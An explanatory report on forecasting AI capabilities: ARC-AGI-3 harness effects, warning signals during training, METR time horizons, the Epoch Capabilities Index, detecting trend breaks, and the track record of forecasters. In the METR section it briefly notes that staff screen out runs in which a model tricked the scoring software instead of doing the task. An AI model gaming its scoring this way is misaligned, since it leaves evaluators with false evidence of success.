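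Even this split depends on the reasoning setting. Changing the harness added 36 points at Astra's maximum reasoning effort and 80 at low effort, where the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. Presumably a model needs less reasoning before each move when its earlier work is kept in memory. But memory alone was not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games.

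Some evidence also suggests that earlier models could have scored far higher than they officially did. At the launch in March, Particle.news reported that a custom harness had raised Claude's score to 97.1% on one of the games, when its overall score was 0.25%. A harness built for one game is weak evidence about the rest. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims a much broader improvement, saying its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If that is correct, most of the ability existed in July, before Astra came out. But the company is describing its own product, and ARC Prize still lists Opus 5 at 30.16%.

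ARC Prize defends its Standard harness by arguing that shared conditions make companies' models comparable, and that a future human-level AI should be able to cope with those conditions. OpenAI replies that its settings match what people get in ChatGPT. The Standard score is better for tracking progress in models, while the adapter score is probably closer to what a customer would notice. A forecaster should record both but never plot them as a single trend.

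ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. The later scores are therefore probably adapter results too, and don't show whether anyone has beaten 62.7% under Standard conditions.

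Some smaller models have hardly improved on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series. Different harnesses may account for part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap. Still, a person who uses a smaller model could easily miss a jump that has already happened in frontier models.

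ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in frontier capabilities. Its testers had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even after they could solve the games. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The testers concluded that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This nearly all-or-nothing pattern probably helps explain why scores rose so steeply.

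How much AI improved overall is much less clear. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is human-level AI. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the score on the older ARC-AGI-2 rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%, but it had little room left to rise. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started too close to zero to show earlier progress, so neither benchmark measures the size of the jump well. An index that combines many benchmarks, such as the ECI, is a better measure.

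### Warning signs during training

If an ability forms at a particular point in training, developers might be able to predict it. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed fine-tuning smaller models, which means giving them extra training on a task, and using the results to predict when larger models would manage the task without that help. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a July 2026 preprint, Howe instead tries to predict when an ability will appear within a single training run.

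Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had two layers and learned the same artificial language, and they differed only in their random starting points. Howe wanted to predict the emergence of one ability, copying a repeated sequence. This ability requires a component called an induction head, which builds on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. Howe measured the simpler component throughout training and treated its formation as a warning that the copying ability would follow.

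The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, where a step is one round of adjustments to the model. In the median run, the alarm came 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training completed by the time the model learned to copy. Models with earlier alarms almost always learned to copy earlier too (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). A rule based on the model's loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so in effect it detected the change as it happened.

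Howe used half of the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, intended to cover 90% of new cases. It covered all 15 of the remaining runs. The rule, fixed in advance, then covered all ten runs of a wider model and nine of ten runs in a different artificial language.

To check for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for other reasons, and all ten models that could not learn to copy set off the alarm. When the alarm also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, none of the ten set it off.

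The appropriate version of the alarm produced no false alarms across 33 such models, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The 975-step rule failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving either the size of each adjustment or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. A proportional rule was more reliable. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the ability, so multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 estimates when the ability will appear. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an estimate of step 6,545, with a range of 6,105 to 7,480. In a final test with new settings, ranges calculated this way included the step at which the ability appeared in all five runs, but the range for this example is more than four times as wide as the original interval.

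Howe acknowledges that the method has not yet been shown to work on frontier models. Researchers know what comes before an induction head, but not what comes before most of the abilities they worry about. A company also trains a frontier model once, not 30 times, and has no matching models that are unable to learn the ability. In seven sets of publicly available models, with up to about a billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), the component formed before the ability. But each set had only one run per configuration, so Howe couldn't use them to test the timing of individual runs.

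Howe, the preprint's only author, ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card and registered the predictions in a personal repository instead of with a third party. To Howe's credit, the preprint reports many failures. In experiments on grokking, where a model abruptly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, alarm thresholds tuned on one kind of task did not work on another. One signal that seemed to give very early warning failed when Howe tested it on new runs.

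Even if the method carried over, the warning would reach the developer, not the public. If an ability arrived on day 60 of a training run, the warning would come around day 51, probably long before outsiders knew the model existed. The method would also miss every jump that comes from better software. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games without further training.

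## Extending trend lines and spotting a break

Models reach top scores on most benchmarks too quickly for those benchmarks to support a long forecast. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the harder replacement tests aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoid this problem by placing models from different years on one scale, so a forecaster can extend the trend line and check whether its slope has changed.

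### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them.

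METR then runs the model six times on each task, and staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring software instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b log₂ t)))

Here b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a is the model's level on very short tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

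For a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of five hours and b = 0.6, the curve predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks and 23% on 20-hour tasks. It predicts 99% success only on tasks a person could do in a minute and a half or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

At its 50% horizon, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

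| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

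In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a mathematical penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is only about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

The human times are a bigger source of doubt. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that METR had timed people on only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task really took people twice as long, every horizon would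 double and the slope would stay the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. That could happen if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objected to using human time as a measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) now gives that objection some statistical support. It reanalysed results from 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range, so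 forecasters have reason to be wary of treating it as typical.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Its tasks involve no other people or agents, for instance, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR accepts these limits and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of somebody's job. But the benchmark is still useful for forecasting well-specified software work, which is what it measures. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the time horizons differed widely in length.

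### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI takes a different approach that needs no human times. Its table of results has many models, many benchmarks and a lot of gaps, since nobody runs every old model on every new test. The ECI uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

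C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 50% on a new one. Model B has taken only the new test and scores 80%. Because A took both tests, their results can be put on one scale. If α is 1 for both tests, B should score about 97% on the old one. Chains of such overlaps make it possible to compare models released years apart.

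The S-shape also corrects for the way raw scores understate progress near a test's maximum. On a test with this curve, a gain in capability that would raise a score from 50% to 72% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Only the gaps between scores and the slope over time are informative. The scale has no natural zero, so it would be meaningless to call Astra a third more capable than GPT-4. The index also doesn't reflect any skill that none of its benchmarks tests.

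### One year on from 16 hours

METR's January figures give a different doubling time for each starting year. They also show how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks, because METR calculated it with both its old set of 170 tasks and its new set of 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
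| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The values for 2019 are nearly identical partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their old results in both columns. METR usually rounds the long-run figure to seven months, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) did when it introduced the measure. Estimates from later in 2026 fell between the extremes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

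To extrapolate, a forecaster multiplies today's horizon by 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time). Starting from 16 hours, the results are:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time until the horizon is a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 53 hours | 24 months |
| Four months | 128 hours | 14 months |
| 89 days | 275 hours | 10 months |

The data hardly differ between the rows. A forecaster who includes models from 2019 expects that in a year AI will manage a little more than a week of work, while one who starts in 2024 expects more than a month and a half. Both could say they are following the METR trend. Without rounding, the long-run figure gives 58 hours instead of 53.

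One way to choose between the windows is to test each on past data. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. Extrapolating six months from there gives 5.4 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 8.5 hours with four months, and 12.5 hours with 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at 12 hours, closest to the estimate from the shortest window, but METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes, so the result is compatible with all three. David Rein of METR wrote at the time that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

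The starting point is uncertain for the same reason. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to forecast the date of a one-month horizon to the nearest quarter.

A long window contains more models, so one odd result matters less, but it may average periods with different slopes. A short window follows the recent pace but is more easily distorted by noise. The 89-day figure deserves more weight only if the trend broke around 2024.

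### Finding a break

To look for a break, an analyst fits a line that can bend once, at a date T, with slope b before T and slope c after. For each plausible T, the analyst finds the b and c that give the smallest errors, then keeps the best-fitting combination.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, even if the bend reflects only noise, and being free to put the bend anywhere makes a false one easier to find. An analyst can check for this by generating many artificial datasets from a straight line with realistic scatter, running the same search on each, and counting how often a bend improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data.

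Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits a trend line with two slopes to the best ECI score at each date, using data up to December 2025. The best fit puts the break in April 2024. After the break, the top score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than the 8 points a year before it. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted.

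The measured speedup depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. GPT-4, o1 and GPT-6 Astra came out at 21-month intervals. The score rose by 16.5 points in the first interval and by 24.7 in the second, only 50% more. The first interval includes eight months of the faster period, which shrinks the difference.

Growth in the time horizon appears to have sped up by about the same amount. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points, every four months. These are close to METR's long-run figure and the later readings, respectively. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both measures are based on many of the same models, often tested on similar kinds of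 task.

### How long a break takes to show

Suppose the slope rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the two rates Epoch AI found, and assume that individual scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between the old line and the new one then grows by 7 points a year, so it reaches two standard deviations, or 4 points, after about seven months.

Even then, a new model has only an even chance of scoring above the 4-point threshold, because scatter is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. For an 84% chance, the gap has to reach 6 points, which takes about ten months. These estimates assume the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and a new leading model comes out at the right moment.

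| Slope before | Slope after | Time until the gap is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 7 months |
| 15 points a year | 30 points a year | 3 months |
| 15 points a year | 18 points a year | 16 months |

A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms. Even at two standard deviations, a score exceeds the threshold by chance about 2.3% of the time. Someone who checks 20 models against an unchanged trend has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two high scores in a row, as AI Impacts did in its historical work, removes most false alarms but means waiting for another model.

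In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Anson Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects breaks and concluded that it can pick up rapid accelerations. That fits the table, in which a doubling of the current pace shows within months. Their method also improves on the simple calculation by using many models and benchmarks together, so errors in individual scores partly cancel out. But neither approach is likely to catch a modest acceleration early. A forecaster who sees no break can reasonably rule out a large one that began last year, but could still be missing a small one that began last month.

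### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend on the institute's cybersecurity tasks. The same month, Marcus argued that the model was near the trend on the ECI.

The cyber result and the normal-looking average could easily both be right. Suppose a model is a year ahead of trend in one field, which is worth 15 points, and on trend everywhere else. If that field counts for a tenth of an index, the index rises 1.5 points above trend, which is less than the scatter assumed above. The cyber result is still the one to use for forecasting attacks on computer systems, but it doesn't show that the model has leapt ahead in law or medicine. METR's time horizon can't settle the matter because the model's result is right where the test stops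 being reliable.

There is also a dispute about whether progress returned to its usual rate after Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that one can argue from public models alone that Mythos was a one-off step, with the usual rate of progress before and after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they move steadily further from the old trend, as they would after a break.

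Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment. METR thinks AI assistance in research explains most of the acceleration.

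Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gave reasons for caution about the index itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Naam adds that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve quickly while the frontier moves at its usual pace.

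So far, the public frontier shows no second break of this size. If the best ECI score had started to rise twice as fast in October 2025, it would have been near 180 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, and extending the trend of 15 points a year from GPT-5 gives 166. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows only a slightly faster pace, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic may have sped up, but the public trend would show that only after Anthropic released the models, and only if they scored higher than everyone else's.

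### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

A benchmark saturates when the best models can do nearly everything in it. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model completes and longer ones that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. If a model solved every task, METR could rule out a short horizon but not one of a week or a year.

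A saturated benchmark can support a lower bound for a forecast but not an upper bound. When the tasks behind METR's chart are saturated, a little luck on a few long ones can look like an acceleration. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of the previous months was real or a statistical artefact.

METR has partly responded by testing models on a few specially chosen difficult tasks. It used five to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), including a competition to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in rating philosophical and conceptual arguments. These tests provide some information about one model, but five tasks with no earlier results are not enough to draw a trend line.

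Adding harder tasks is the more lasting solution. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

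New tasks also change the scale. When METR moved to its 228-task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Anyone who compared old GPT-4 results with new GPT-5 results would have counted that 55% rise as progress, when it came entirely from the change of tasks. Drawing one trend line through old and new results requires first testing some old models on the new tasks.

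The quickest workaround is to estimate the horizon from another measure. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That may be right, but it assumes that the relationship between the index and the horizon holds beyond the range where anybody has checked it. Todd's figure is a forecast of what METR would measure, so it shouldn't be plotted as a METR measurement.

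A forecaster can prepare for a benchmark to saturate. "The 50% horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of 2027" is a poor forecast unless it specifies which tasks count and how the forecast will be judged if METR can't measure that far. Once the benchmark saturates, a forecaster can restart from the last reliable value, with a range that widens for every month since that measurement.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

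The same models have much shorter time horizons in records of real work than on benchmarks. Naam estimated from data published by OpenAI and Google that agents doing internal research tasks succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code and would finish sooner, so the same task counts as shorter. Naam cites an estimate that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which still leaves a factor of three or four. His OpenAI figure would also be lower without its adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

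The trend depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's type of curve through the two percentages for each month gives a rough idea of the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
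|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. These estimates are uncertain because they rely on a curve drawn through only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns, according to iXBT, that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they delegated harder tasks, the percentages understate the progress. Still, Naam's more detailed analysis also finds slow growth at 80%, whereas the 50% and 80% horizons on METR's benchmark have grown at very similar rates. In 2026, people who can discard a failed attempt and try again would have noticed a big improvement, while those who need the work to be right the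 first time may have noticed almost none.

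## How well people have forecast AI progress

A trend line includes only past measurements, so it leaves out things like a promising training method that nobody has scaled up yet or a chip shortage that everyone in the industry expects. Forecasters can account for such things but may misjudge them. Over the past five years, enough forecasters have made predictions with specific numbers and dates for us to judge their accuracy.

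### From a hunch to a score

To turn a hunch such as "AI will soon be brilliant at maths" into a forecast, someone has to specify an event, a deadline and a way of deciding whether the event happened, and then assign a probability.

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast AI progress for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One question was whether AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

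The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, in which the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

| Forecast | Score if AI wins gold | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Coin flip, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

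Some authors add the squared error on the probability of "no", which doubles every figure.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 10% to sound decisive or 50% to sound cautious.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 times. Over many questions, about a tenth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen.

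Combining several people's forecasts usually helps. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 10%, 40% and 70%, and it happens. Their squared errors average 0.42, but the squared error of their average forecast, 40%, is 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the figures are 0.22 and 0.16. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts, so the more people disagree, the more averaging improves on a typical member of the group. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

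Averaging forecasts can't remove a mistake that all the forecasters share, though. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are much tidier than the situations in which people usually need a forecast.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Olympiad was the biggest of four AI surprises among the tournament questions that had resolved by 2025. The other three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

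| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models led to all four events, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one mistake than to four separate ones. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

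The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because they expected more progress in general. That expectation made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

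Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Even the median forecast didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors such rules. Both rules fail when there is a jump, but a forecaster should still have a specific reason for departing from the trend.

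### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores for the next four years. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from about 7% to 12.7% by June 2022. A model called Minerva reached 50.3% by then, roughly what they had expected for 2025.

Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Steinhardt (2023) recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. By June 2023, the best score was 69.6%.

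People who took Minerva into account did much better. Steinhardt registered his forecasts in July 2022, and the results for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but badly underestimated MMLU for the second year running. Two benchmarks are a small sample, but these results suggest that forecasting is easier just after a jump than just before one.

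Some surprises come from secrecy, which forecasting skill can't fully overcome. A participant commented under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did.

Some recent forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

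A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on a handful of answers. The top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The panel was too pessimistic, but the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

A survey in April and May 2026 gives better evidence. The longest 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, METR's slower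 long-run pace, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027. So the experts were, knowingly or not, forecasting a marked slowdown.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. This finding favors the view he argued in March 2025, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

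### Forecasts that were too high

The best-documented overestimate is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

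| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on the authors' choice to average across categories of prediction, such as revenue and computing power. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the authors consider less informative. They also scored their own predictions, though it helps that they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

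Their way of updating is easy to copy. The scenario's takeoff ran from January 2027, 21 months after publication, to December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

However, a constant percentage may be too simple. In 2025, progress on 80% time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as one version of the model predicted. But that version predicts accelerating growth, with a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To reach that from the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR reported in May, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year. A forecast can match one year's progress and still be badly wrong about the next, especially if it predicts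 acceleration.

The scenario was also less of a forecast than its title suggests. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. At best, then, Kokotajlo thought the events were about as likely to come later as earlier. Lifland also says they added detail to make the scenario more useful to think through, accepting that each detail made it less likely to come true as written.

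Company heads have missed dates more plainly. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, though hard to evaluate because AI is so much better at some things than others. It also records that Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, which was specific enough to show that his prediction was clearly wrong.

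Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date still ahead. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more precisely and puts the chance of reaching it by then at about 6%. It also gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

Todd's comparison is more favorable to company leaders. He estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months. If that holds, their dates are useful as the early end of a range.

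### Why AGI dates are decades apart

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, on the panel's definition | 2047 |
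| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI, on the panel's definition | 2050 |

All but the first date are medians. The forecasters disagree less than the table suggests, because they are forecasting different events.

The panel's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. One occupation where AI falls short of this standard is enough to delay the date, even if AI has already transformed all the others.

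The panel's dates are also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and the median date if it happens is 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

On Metaculus, the median forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while benchmark scores kept rising. This is partly because the definition requires a single system to meet several conditions, including passing a strict Turing test and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Better mathematics scores won't resolve the question if no one has run the other tests.

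A median forecast also moves later simply because time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 gives an event a 10% chance in each of the ten years to 2034. The median is the end of 2029. If nothing happens in 2025, nine equally likely years remain and the median moves to mid-2030, even though the forecaster has learned only that the event didn't happen in the first year. The median moves earlier only if evidence of faster progress outweighs this drift. Some forecasters also became more cautious. AI 2027, for example, pushed its dates back during 2025.

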